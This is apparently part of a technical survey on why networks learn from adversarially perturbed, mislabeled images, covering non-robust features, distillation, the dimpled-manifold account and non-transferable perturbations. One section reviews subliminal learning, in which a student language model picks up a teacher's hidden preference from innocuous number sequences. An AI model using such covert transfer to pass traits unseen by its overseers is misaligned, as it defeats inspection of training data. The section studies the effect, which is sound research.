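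An averaging classifier would probably fail on real photographs with the original budget of 0.5. If the average pictures of two classes differ by just five of the 256 brightness levels in each color value, |w| is about 0.54, which already exceeds that budget.

### What real data must have

The shifted-target result requires data with at least two kinds of direction. Some must still indicate the original class after the perturbation, while others must be fragile enough that a small perturbation can reverse which class they indicate. The classifier must also give the fragile directions enough weight, which simple averaging does not do.

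Ilyas and colleagues analyze a model with this property. Its two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The maximum-likelihood classifier predicts the sign of ⟨Σ⁻¹μ, x⟩, so it gives high weight to directions in which the data vary little.

A made-up example shows how this classifier can succeed with flipped labels. Each input has a visible coordinate, with class means of ±5 and a standard deviation of 5, and a faint one, with class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The visible coordinate alone predicts the class with 84% accuracy, and the faint one alone with 98%. The first classifier gives the visible coordinate a weight of 0.2 and the faint one a weight of 20, so an attack with ε = 0.5 changes the faint coordinate by almost 0.5 and the visible one by only 0.005.

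After the attack, inputs labeled +1 average −4.995 on the visible coordinate and 0.3 on the faint one. A second maximum-likelihood classifier trained on this data gets weights of about −0.2 and 30. The weight on the visible coordinate has the wrong sign, but the faint coordinate usually outweighs it, so the classifier is 94% accurate on clean inputs.

The perturbation must still exceed the average distance to the first classifier's boundary. Here that distance is only 0.25, because the faint coordinate has so much weight. The outcome can reverse if the visible coordinate is more predictive. If its standard deviation were a third as large, the visible coordinate alone would give 99.9% accuracy, and the second classifier's accuracy would fall to 24%.

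Having more than two classes also makes above-chance accuracy easier. With two classes, a classifier that predicts the flipped label more often than the true one must have accuracy below 50%, but with ten, it can predict the shifted label most often and still beat the 10% expected by chance. Suppose each class's score has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean score is 1.5 for the shifted label, 1 for the true label and 0 for the other eight. The classifier then predicts the shifted label about 43% of the time and the true label about 23%.

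These examples may not be a reliable guide to real networks. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) describes a case where a similar model was misleading. A linear classifier could still learn from adversarial training with perturbations so large that the data seem completely mislabeled. With class means of ±1, its accuracy was 84.06% at ε = 20, compared with 84.12% without perturbations.

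This happens because the attack changes direction whenever the weight changes sign. One step pushes a negative weight up by more than it pushes a positive weight down, so the weight is positive most of the time. Hayes found that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 could not learn this way. The averaging classifier with flipped labels is misleading in the opposite way, since it fails where real networks succeed.

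### Which association do real networks prefer?

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the second network predicted the true label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. The other eight classes shared the remaining 40.1%, or about 5% each, so the visible content made the shifted label about three times as common as each of the other wrong labels on average.

In the control, the network predicted the shifted label more often, by 65.5% to 5.8%. This fits the linear examples, in which failed attacks cannot overcome systematically wrong labels. But even the control's weak perturbations had a considerable effect. Without them, shifting the labels would only rename the classes, and the network should score about 95% on the new names instead of 65.5%.

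Kumano and colleagues also ran their image experiments with shifted targets. The table compares the resulting accuracy on the true labels with the earlier random-target results.

| Test set | Limit on total length: random / shifted | Limit per pixel: random / shifted | Limit on number of pixels: random / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% / 38.4% | 89.1% / 10.3% | 28.4% / 0.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% / 25.1% | 61.4% / 22.9% | 10.5% / 1.31% |
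| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% / 42.8% | 77.2% / 51.5% | 54.9% / 16.8% |

Shifting the targets lowered accuracy in every case. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of limited length gave 42.8% with shifted targets, close to the original 43.7%. On MNIST, perturbations with a per-pixel limit gave 89.1% with random targets but chance accuracy with shifted ones. Success with random targets therefore does not reliably predict success with shifted targets.

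The few-pixel results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are far below chance, which suggests that those networks mostly learned the shifted rule. Accuracy on the true labels alone isn't enough to tell whether a network predicted the true label or the shifted label more often in results such as the 25.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The visible content may have more influence on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because digits are easier to recognize from their shapes.

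### Nearly orthogonal data with flipped labels

In the proof for nearly orthogonal data, Theorem 4.1 gives the second network's boundary for any choice of targets, but Theorem 4.2, which concludes that the two networks agree, requires random targets. Kumano and colleagues estimate that without random targets, the image term and the perturbation term grow at the same rate, d/√N for a typical test input. They conclude that learning from perturbations is feasible because the mislabeled images do not dominate. But when the rates are equal, which term is larger depends on their constant factors.

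The constants are easy to work out for exactly orthogonal inputs of equal length R in two equally large classes. If S is the average of y_n⟨x_n, z⟩, the second network's prediction for z with flipped labels is the sign of

S · (ε√N/R − 1).

The first network's prediction is the sign of S, so the networks agree only if ε exceeds R/√N, the distance from each training input to the boundary. The theorem requires ε to be well below this distance, so wherever it applies, the two networks disagree on every input.

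A larger perturbation can work in this special case. If ε is exactly twice the distance to the boundary, the attack reflects every input across the boundary, and the reflected inputs are still orthogonal. The underlying boundary theorem then applies to the second network, which agrees with the first everywhere. Theorem 4.1 excludes this case because its condition uses a worst-case bound on how perturbations affect the inner products.

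In Appendix H of the same paper, Kumano and colleagues try to explain success with flipped labels by adding assumptions. They assume that each training image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part, that the parts of different images are nearly orthogonal, and that the first network's boundary depends only on the non-robust parts. They cite four earlier studies as empirical support for the last assumption. Li and Li (2024) provide some theoretical support for it in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, where they prove that standard training on a certain kind of structured data mainly learns the non-robust feature.

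The appendix considers a test input made up of the non-robust parts of all the training images. It estimates that the perturbations contribute a term of order √N and the mislabeled images one of order 1, so the networks agree when N and d are large. However, the paper doesn't derive the second estimate, which appears to be too small. The mislabeled images still contain their own non-robust parts, now with flipped labels, and these contribute a term of order √N with the opposite sign.

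After this correction, the outcome again depends on constants. If the non-robust parts are orthogonal and have length R_non, ε must exceed R_non/√N. This threshold can be much smaller than R/√N, so the added assumptions help, much as the faint coordinate did in the example above. But the appendix uses a test input with no robust part. A real test image has one, which would push the prediction toward the wrong label.

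The assumption about the boundary is also hard to justify. The boundary depends on whole images in the theorem the proof relies on, and the 65.5% accuracy on shifted labels in the control experiment shows that ordinary training can use robust features extensively.

### Wide networks with any targets

The agreement theorems for wide networks are special cases of Theorems D.17 and D.18 in Kumano and colleagues' appendix, which allow any targets and a broad class of losses. Theorem D.17 covers training on the perturbations alone. Flipping a target also reverses its perturbation, so the product of the two stays the same. The choice of targets matters mainly through how evenly they are split between the two labels. The theorem therefore covers flipped labels about as well as random ones, but the training set contains no images for the labels to contradict.

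Theorem D.18 covers perturbed images. With the simplest loss, its condition on the second network is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

|ĝ(z)| > 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + I(z)),

where I(z) is the absolute value of the average of t_n Φ(x_n + r_n, z)(⟨x_n, z⟩ + 1). This is the interference from the original images. With random targets, it shrinks as the number of examples grows. With flipped labels, nothing cancels, and I(z) is roughly as large as |f̂(z)|, the sum that determines the first network's prediction.

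For an ordinary ReLU, ĝ(z) is at most about half of f̂(z) when the weights Φ vary little, as they do for photographs. The condition then requires ε to be at least about 2√d if the hidden constants are 1. For CIFAR-10, ε would have to be at least about 111, but even changing every color value from 0 to 1 moves a picture by only 55. Theorem D.18 is valid for flipped labels, but it probably doesn't apply to any real perturbation of these images.

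Much of this gap comes from the theorem's loose upper bound on the length of the input gradient. With the actual length and nearly equal weights Φ, the requirement becomes roughly ε > |w|, as in the linear example. A wide network trained with the simplest loss weights all training images almost equally, so a tighter bound alone would not explain the shifted-target result.

Other losses give each training example its own coefficient, and suitable coefficients could put more weight on faint directions, as the maximum-likelihood classifier does. Theorem D.18 allows for such coefficients but doesn't determine them, so a proof for shifted targets would have to show that training produces them.

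## Is the second network only copying the first?

Every perturbation in the relabeled training set comes from the first network, so the second network might just be copying it. Knowledge distillation does this deliberately, by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that perturbation learning is an indirect form of distillation, because labels produced with a trained network contain information about it even when all of them are wrong.

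### Learning from errors without perturbations

To show that learning from mislabeled images doesn't require perturbations, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test images. Wallace then relabeled all 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. Another ResNet-18, trained on only these photographs from new random weights, classified 49.7% of the clean test images correctly.

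The wrong labels in this set are not arbitrary. In their reply to Wallace, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such errors learns the same association, which helps it classify test images if frogs often appear against green in the test set.

This kind of learning can't rely on averaging alone, as the earlier linear example shows. With 1,000 training examples, the first classifier in that example is about 98% accurate. Suppose we collect a very large number of new inputs that it gets wrong, multiply each by its wrong label, and use the plain average as a classifier. That classifier would be only about 4% accurate, because the average contains the part of μ that the first classifier missed, with the wrong sign. A classifier that fits every label would do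 much better. Given enough of these inputs, it would have to match the first classifier, whose boundary separates all these labels perfectly. Perturbations are easier to learn from in this example, since a plain average is enough.

In Wallace's second experiment, a network trained to 99.1% accuracy on MNIST digits labeled the Fashion-MNIST training images as digits, so every label was wrong (a dress might become an "8"). A new network trained only on these mislabeled clothing images reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits. Rescaling the clothing images to match the mean and variance of the digit images raised this to 94.5%. The labels could pass on little information, since a choice among ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits and all 60,000 labels together contain no more than about 25 kilobytes.

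In a third experiment, Wallace gave 32 random points in a unit square random binary labels and trained a small network to fit all of them. An attack then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's predictions. A second network, trained on the moved points with their new labels, gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Coin flips would do that well only about 1% of the time. However, a random point's nearest neighbor in this square is typically about 0.09 away, so the perturbations are large enough to carry a point past its neighbors. The example therefore illustrates distillation but is weak evidence for claims about photographs.

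### Does a good copy need useful features?

Engstrom and colleagues accept much of Wallace's account but distinguish between copying weights and copying features. They rule out copying weights because perturbation learning works across architectures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the ResNet-50's shifted-target set, and most of them arrange their weights differently from a ResNet-50, so they couldn't have inherited its weights directly. Ilyas and colleagues got the same result when they trained different architectures on two other datasets, whose images they had altered until a trained network's last hidden layer responded to them almost as it did to other images.

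The architectures that learned best from the shifted-target set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted this, because both results should depend on how much an architecture learns the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. But the trend also follows from Wallace's account, since an architecture that tends to learn similar functions to a ResNet-50 should be better at copying one and should also share more of its weaknesses. The trend therefore doesn't favor either explanation, and it rests on only five architectures.

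The more important part of the reply repeats the argument against World 1. A network that copied useless features would fail on clean images, so the features the second network copied must be useful. Engstrom and colleagues call this copying "feature distillation" and say it is exactly their hypothesis. They add that ordinary training is distillation in the same sense, with the human labelers as teachers.

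They also doubt that labels alone could determine a deep network. Their argument uses a classifier type's VC dimension, the largest number of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is k, they argue, specifying one of these classifiers takes at least k labeled points. For linear classifiers, k is about the number of input dimensions, so a moderate number of labels could be enough. For deep networks, k exceeds the size of the training set, so very different networks can fit the same labels. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random Gaussian inputs, and Nakkiran's perturbations, from which a second network learns almost nothing.

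The capacity argument shows that copying isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely. Training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit a set of labels than others, and a copy only has to agree with the original on natural images. The Fashion-MNIST experiment succeeded despite neural networks' large capacity. A perturbation can also provide much more information than a label. For a linear classifier, a single perturbation gives the exact direction of the weight vector, while a label gives only the side of the boundary an input is on.

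### Agreement is not accuracy

The theorems by Kumano and colleagues closely fit Wallace's account. In both papers, they conclude that the second network makes the same prediction as the first, and their conclusion does not involve the true label. In the wide-network paper, they explicitly ask whether the second network can mimic the first, regardless of whether the first classifies its own training set correctly.

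Agreement limits how much less accurate the second network can be than the first. If the first network is right on a fraction p of test images and the two networks agree on a fraction q, the second is right on at least p + q − 1. With p = 95% and q = 90%, the second network's accuracy is at least 85%. But if there are two classes and the first network is at chance, a second network that always agrees with it is also at chance.

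The theorems therefore explain clean test accuracy only with the added assumption that the first network generalizes. Experiments show that it does on CIFAR-10, and a 2023 theorem by Frei and colleagues proves it for clustered data. Neither paper by Kumano and colleagues proves that the first network generalizes.

This premise did not hold in the synthetic experiment by Kumano and colleagues. The first network had memorized arbitrary labels, and the second network recovered up to 99% of them from the perturbations, even though what the first had memorized was useless for classifying anything new. Wallace's 32-point example is a smaller case of the same effect.

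This result is compatible with the reply by Engstrom and colleagues, who also expect useless features to pass to the second network. Kumano and colleagues tested the second network on the inputs whose labels the first had memorized. The CIFAR-10 test images, however, are new to both networks, so memorized labels don't help. The second network can reach high accuracy on them only if the perturbations transmit what the first network learned and some of that applies to new images.

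In the proof for nearly orthogonal data, copying the first network is the same as learning from the data, because the second network copies the vector q, a weighted sum of training images multiplied by their labels. This vector is a useful feature of the data if the classes differ consistently, but with random labels it only encodes which label went with which image.

A more direct test of copying in real networks would be to check whether the second network repeats the first network's errors. A copy should make those particular errors more often than an independently trained network with the same accuracy. Clean accuracy can't show this because it measures only how many images a network classifies correctly.

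### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described a related effect in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their setup. A teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes acquires the preference for cats, although the numbers contain no reference to cats. As in perturbation learning, a model learns something that a person would not see in the data.

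Cloud and colleagues also built a version with images. The network has ten outputs for the MNIST digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. On average, the students classified 55.28% of digits correctly, without having seen a digit or a digit label in training.

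The theorem that Cloud and colleagues offer as an explanation is about a single small training step. Let both networks start at the weights θ₀, and let training move the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. The student then takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If Δ is small, that difference is JΔ, where the matrix J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The student's step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and its inner product with Δ is a positive multiple of

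⟨Δ, JᵀJΔ⟩ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs it trains on. If Δ was a gradient step that lowered some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step can't raise that loss, and normally lowers it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the same effect through the network's shared hidden layers and shows that the number of auxiliary outputs limits how many independent directions can pass from teacher to student.

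*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original proof as local, meaning it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's. Kitkana and Arora found that the alignment persists weakly in the MNIST version: it was positive on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.008. When they removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, about chance, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The weak alignment therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect in this setting.

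The theorem depends on shared starting weights. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between its outputs and the teacher's also reflects their unrelated random starting weights, so reducing that difference need not move the student in the direction Δ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that a student can recover a trait from the shift it causes in the teacher's outputs only if the two models share the structure that connects the trait to those outputs.

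In contrast, the two networks in the wide-network proof by Kumano and colleagues have independent starting weights. This is possible because the signal is in the pixels, and a sum of training images is the same for every network. The auxiliary outputs in the MNIST version don't have a shared meaning across networks, since random weights determine what each output responds to. The theorem on subliminal learning therefore can't explain perturbation learning, even though the two effects are similar.

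| Experiment | Training inputs | Training signal | Starting weights | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, errors | Unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | First network's wrong predictions | Independent | 49.7% (CIFAR-10) |
| Wallace, clothing | Fashion-MNIST pictures | Digits predicted by first network | Independent | 91.04% (MNIST) |
| Kitkana and Arora | Random noise | Three auxiliary outputs | Shared | 55.28% (MNIST) |
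| Ilyas and colleagues, shifted targets | Perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs | Target labels | Independent | 43.7% (CIFAR-10) |

Subliminal learning and learning from perturbations also respond differently to changes in the setup. Li and colleagues find that subliminal learning works better with random noise than with real data, while perturbations on noise taught networks nothing about CIFAR-10. Training the teacher for longer can reduce how much of what it learned is recoverable in subliminal learning, according to *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. In the wide-network proof, training the first network for longer makes the perturbations purer if the network is wide enough.

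A student language model can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many teacher-student pairs from Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly available models. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. For OLMo, the figures were 86% and 9.6 points for the same model, and 37% and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and training data.

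Simple statistics that any model can pick up may carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that preserved how often the teacher chose each number but made the numbers independent of each other. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The test used only students that matched their teachers, so it doesn't show that number frequencies cause transfer between different models. If number frequencies do cause it, that transfer would resemble perturbation learning more closely than the original theorem does, because both models would be using a signal in the data itself.

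### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the relabeling result through the shape of the decision boundary, without assuming that the images contain hidden features. They start from the observation that natural images occupy only a thin sheet, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space of all possible pixel values.

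In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the sheet. It then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Since the boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet, the shortest path across it leaves the sheet at nearly a right angle. Adversarial perturbations are therefore small, and they look like noise because they don't move an image towards any other natural image.

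The explanation of perturbation learning depends on how high images and boundaries are relative to the sheet. Suppose the first network's boundary between "cat" and everything else passes a distance h below the cats and h above the birds. The attack pushes images through the boundary to a distance h past it, and the second network, like the first, leaves a distance h between its boundary and its training images.

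| Image | Natural height | First boundary | Height after attack | New label | Second boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | −h | −2h | Not cat | −h |
| Bird | 0 | +h | +2h | Cat | +h |

The second boundary is the same as the first, so the second network classifies natural cats and birds correctly. This argument addresses systematically wrong labels, which the proofs by Kumano and colleagues do not explain. It also fits the control experiment with an adversarially trained first network. If an attack moves images by less than h, the second boundary lies on the wrong side of the natural images, and the second network learns the wrong labels.

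However, the argument assumes that the second network will form the same dimples, and training on the perturbed images does little to encourage them. In this two-class picture, every image labeled "cat" is above the sheet and every other image is below it. A flat boundary along the sheet would separate the two groups, with each image 2h from the boundary, twice its distance from the dimpled one. Natural images would then lie exactly on the flat boundary, so the model would not assign them to either class. Random targets lead to the same problem, since images of both classes move up when their target is "cat" and down when it is not.

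The non-robust-feature hypothesis avoids this problem by assuming that natural cats already lie slightly higher than natural birds, so even a flat boundary would classify them correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary and associate the directions that leave the sheet with non-robust features. But if the sheet were perfectly flat and contained every natural image, all of the images would have the same coordinate along any direction perpendicular to it. That coordinate could not correlate with the label, so it would not be a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define one. The two accounts are compatible only if natural images lie slightly off the sheet, at distances that depend on their class.

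Shamir and colleagues tested the geometry on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the classifier's prediction, while the part along the sheet barely affected its scores. This comparison is more informative than the angle between the perturbation and the sheet, because even a random perturbation has only about 10% to 32% of its length along a sheet with a hundredth to a tenth of the full space's dimensions.

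The part of the perturbation along the sheet was small but looked meaningful. An attack that turned an "8" into a "2" darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8, and an attack from "plane" to "ship" colored the grass blue. Some of the perturbation therefore resembles the target class, and with random targets a second network might learn from that part. Training one network on only the perpendicular parts and another on only the parts along the sheet would show how much each contributes.

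Shamir and colleagues describe transfer between different classifiers as the main problem their dimpled manifold model leaves open. Melamed and colleagues later supported part of the model's geometry by proving that a single direction outside the data's subspace can flip the prediction for any point in that subspace. But that direction comes from the network's random starting weights, so independently trained networks would generally have different ones. The model would still need an explanation for why real networks share vulnerable directions.

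## Which adversarial perturbations teach a second network nothing?

Ordinary adversarial perturbations often fool networks the attacker never used. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others, and found that a second network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

### Fooling one network and sparing the rest

Nakkiran starts from the idea that each step of ordinary PGD combines two kinds of change. If the attack pushes a photograph of a dog towards "airplane", the step probably makes the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against a blue sky. That change would affect any network trained on such photographs. The rest of the step exploits peculiarities of the attacked network's weights.

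To keep only the second kind of change, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from new random starting weights. The attack then uses PGD to minimize a combined loss,

L(f, x′, t) + (1/10) Σ L(f_i, x′, y),

where f is the attacked network, the f_i are the ten others, t is the target label and y is the true class. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten confident in the true class. A blue tint would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to find something that affects f alone.

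Nakkiran tested these perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 outside the group of ten, counting a transfer only if that network predicted the target label. Nakkiran then built shifted-target sets and trained second networks on them. The perturbations changed each color value by at most 8/255 or had a total length of at most 2.5, five times the budget in the original experiment.

| Attack | Fools attacked network | Transfers to new network | Second network, true labels | Second network, shifted labels |
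|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Combined loss, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, limit on length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Combined loss, limit on length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fool the attacked network about as reliably as ordinary ones. But the second network learns mainly from the visible content of the mislabeled images, so it classifies a frog as a horse.

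The combined loss may exaggerate this effect. Its second term rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more confident in the true class, so the attack can add frog features to a frog labeled "horse". In the shifted-target set, this would strengthen the wrong rule and make it hard to tell an uninformative perturbation from a misleading one.

Random targets avoid the problem, because added frog features then appear equally often with every label. Crawford and colleagues tried both versions with the combined loss, and the second network reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones. The random-target result is more informative, and it is close to chance, so the second network learned almost nothing from these perturbations that helps it classify clean images.

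### Transfer and learnability

In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argued that this result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. They added it to the earlier comparison of five architectures, and it fit the trend that perturbations which transferred to an architecture more often also taught it more. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues had also repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, which counted a perturbation as transferring only if the other network predicted the target label, and they found the same pattern.

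Engstrom and colleagues also disputed that ordinary PGD leaks only a small amount of useful features. If it did, they argued, a second network would rely mostly on the visible content and predict the shifted label, but theirs predicted the true label more often. Nakkiran's results were mixed, which shows that how much the useful features matter depends on the attack. When ordinary PGD had a limit on the perturbation's length, the second network predicted the true label slightly more often, but with a limit per pixel it favored the shifted label, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

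Neither transfer nor its absence reliably shows whether a second network can learn from a perturbation. A perturbation may contain useful features and still fail Nakkiran's transfer test, because the test counts only the target label. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) studied perturbations that lead two networks to different wrong answers, as when one network classifies a perturbed cat as a dog and another classifies it as a frog. The paper presents evidence that such a perturbation can contain non-robust features of both classes, which the two networks weigh differently. With one single-step attack, these disagreements made up around 20% of cases even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. This limitation of the test probably matters little for Nakkiran's perturbations, since the combined loss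 discourages every wrong answer from the other networks.

Conversely, perturbations may transfer before either network has learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Before training, the adversarial directions of the two networks were almost perpendicular. After one training step on different batches of 128 images, the angle between them fell below 40 degrees, although both networks still had 50% accuracy. BenShmuel expects the same effect even on data with no pattern to learn.

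However, BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90 degrees from 180, so nearly opposite directions would also count as aligned. Early in training, the networks may share an axis but differ in which direction along it corresponds to "cat". One possible cause is that the photographs' shared average dominates the first weight updates. Perturbations along that average would carry little information about the classes.

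Transfer also depends on which networks the attacker compares. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that perturbations hardly transfer between networks trained with different kinds of objective, such as predicting labels and filling in masked parts of images. The ten networks in Nakkiran's attack had the same architecture and task as the attacked network, so what they all share could be specific to ResNet-18s trained to predict labels.

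### How common are such perturbations?

Nakkiran designed the combined loss to avoid shared features. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary PGD produces similar perturbations without being told to. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their predicted class probabilities. Their measure compares this average before and after the attack:

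JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

Here f̃ is the averaged prediction, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between the predictions for a clean image from the true class and one from the target class. A score near 1 means that the other networks' predictions for the original and perturbed images differ about as much as their predictions for a real frog and a real horse. If the perturbation affects only the attacked network, the score is near 0. Because the measure responds to a change towards any class, it avoids the problem that Waseda and colleagues raise.

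Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and scored every successful perturbation. They repeated this for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that scored below each threshold.

| Largest change per pixel | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10, trained with SAM |
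|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks that succeed often exploit something specific to the attacked network, while strong ones almost always change something the networks share. But the weakest attacks usually fail. At 1/255, the ordinary network still classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 3.7% at 3/255. As a share of all test images, successful attacks with scores below 0.10 rise from about a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then become rare as attacks get stronger. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, low scores persisted at higher attack strengths, with 10.3% of successful attacks at 8/255 still scoring below 0.10.

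Crawford and colleagues also estimated how long a perturbation must be to change the shared features and fool the attacked network. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The original relabeling experiment used a budget of 0.5, which is only slightly larger, so its training set may have contained some perturbations from which a second network could learn little. For an adversarially trained network, the average was 1.61. This fits the original control experiment, in which the second network learned much less from such a network's perturbations.

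Training with SAM more than halved the share of low-scoring perturbations at the three smaller sizes, but the average stayed at 0.38. This is good evidence that the two kinds of perturbation exploit different weaknesses, because SAM reduced one kind without making the shared features more robust.

Perturbations that affect only one network are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues perturbed test images using the combined loss, allowing changes of up to 16/255, and then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in training. The attacked network classified about 86% of these images as their true class and only 3.9% as the target class. With ordinary PGD, it still classified 95.1% as the target class. The loss also has a sharp minimum around low-scoring perturbed images, so a small random change often undoes the attack. Part of the 86% could again come from features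 of the true class that the combined loss adds.

Crawford and colleagues expect most perturbations to lie on a spectrum between the two kinds, and they warn that the measure may fail where separate training runs produce very different networks. The measure also assumes the connection between transfer and useful features, so the percentages in the table can't confirm that connection. A more direct test would be to sort ordinary perturbations by score and train separate second networks on the low-scoring and high-scoring ones.

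### Directions left over from the starting weights

Uninformative perturbations could come from a network's random starting weights. If all the data lie in a subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional input space, a two-layer network's hidden weights keep their random starting values throughout training in the ℓ directions orthogonal to that subspace.

Melamed and colleagues prove that these leftover values can be enough to fool the network. Their theorem is about a network of m ReLU units with output weights of ±1/√m, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Let ŵ_i be the part of unit i's weight vector that is perpendicular to the data's subspace. For any input x₀ in the subspace with a positive score N(x₀), the attack adds a positive multiple of

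Σ₋ ŵ_i − Σ₊ ŵ_i,

where Σ₋ and Σ₊ run over the units with negative and positive output weights. For a negative score, the attack uses the opposite direction. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), a perturbation of length at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)

flips the sign of the score, with probability at least 1 − 5(m e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d). Here k is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction.

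The proof uses the fact that random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. When the attack moves an input with a positive score along the sum above, each unit with a negative output weight responds to its own ŵ_i, whose squared length is about ℓ/d. The other units' vectors contribute only about √(ℓm)/d in total, which is smaller when ℓ is much larger than m. The units with negative output weights therefore become more active, and those with positive weights do not. With the perturbation length chosen in the proof, the k units with negative weights alone change the score by roughly eight times its original size, which leaves a margin for the error terms.

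The attack moves every input in the same direction, which contains no information about the classes. It doesn't move an image of a frog any closer to images of horses, since all the frog and horse images lie in a subspace and the attack moves the input out of it.

The theorem is less striking at moderate sizes. Suppose d = 10,000, ℓ = 9,000, the score is 1 and k is a quarter of m. The bound on the perturbation's length is about 48, while an input with entries of around 1 has a length of about 100. The bound stays constant as the dimension grows, so it becomes small relative to the input only in much higher dimensions. In this example, the condition on ℓ also limits the network to 19 hidden units. Wide-network proofs require far more units, but Melamed and colleagues' lower bound on the input gradient outside the subspace, described earlier, holds for any width.

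That lower bound can be combined with Kumano and colleagues' perturbation formula, in which each perturbation is a weighted sum of training inputs plus a remainder from the starting weights. The connection that follows is an inference from the two results and appears in neither paper.

If the data lie in a subspace, the weighted sum does too, so any part of the perturbation outside the subspace belongs to the remainder. If this part makes up nearly the whole perturbation, as it could after short training or with large starting weights, a second network trained on the perturbations alone would change its hidden weights only in directions perpendicular to the subspace. These changes have no effect on clean images, so the network's outputs on them would be the same as before training, apart from a shift due to its biases. Any remainder inside the subspace wouldn't help either, because it also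 comes from random weights that are unrelated to the classes.

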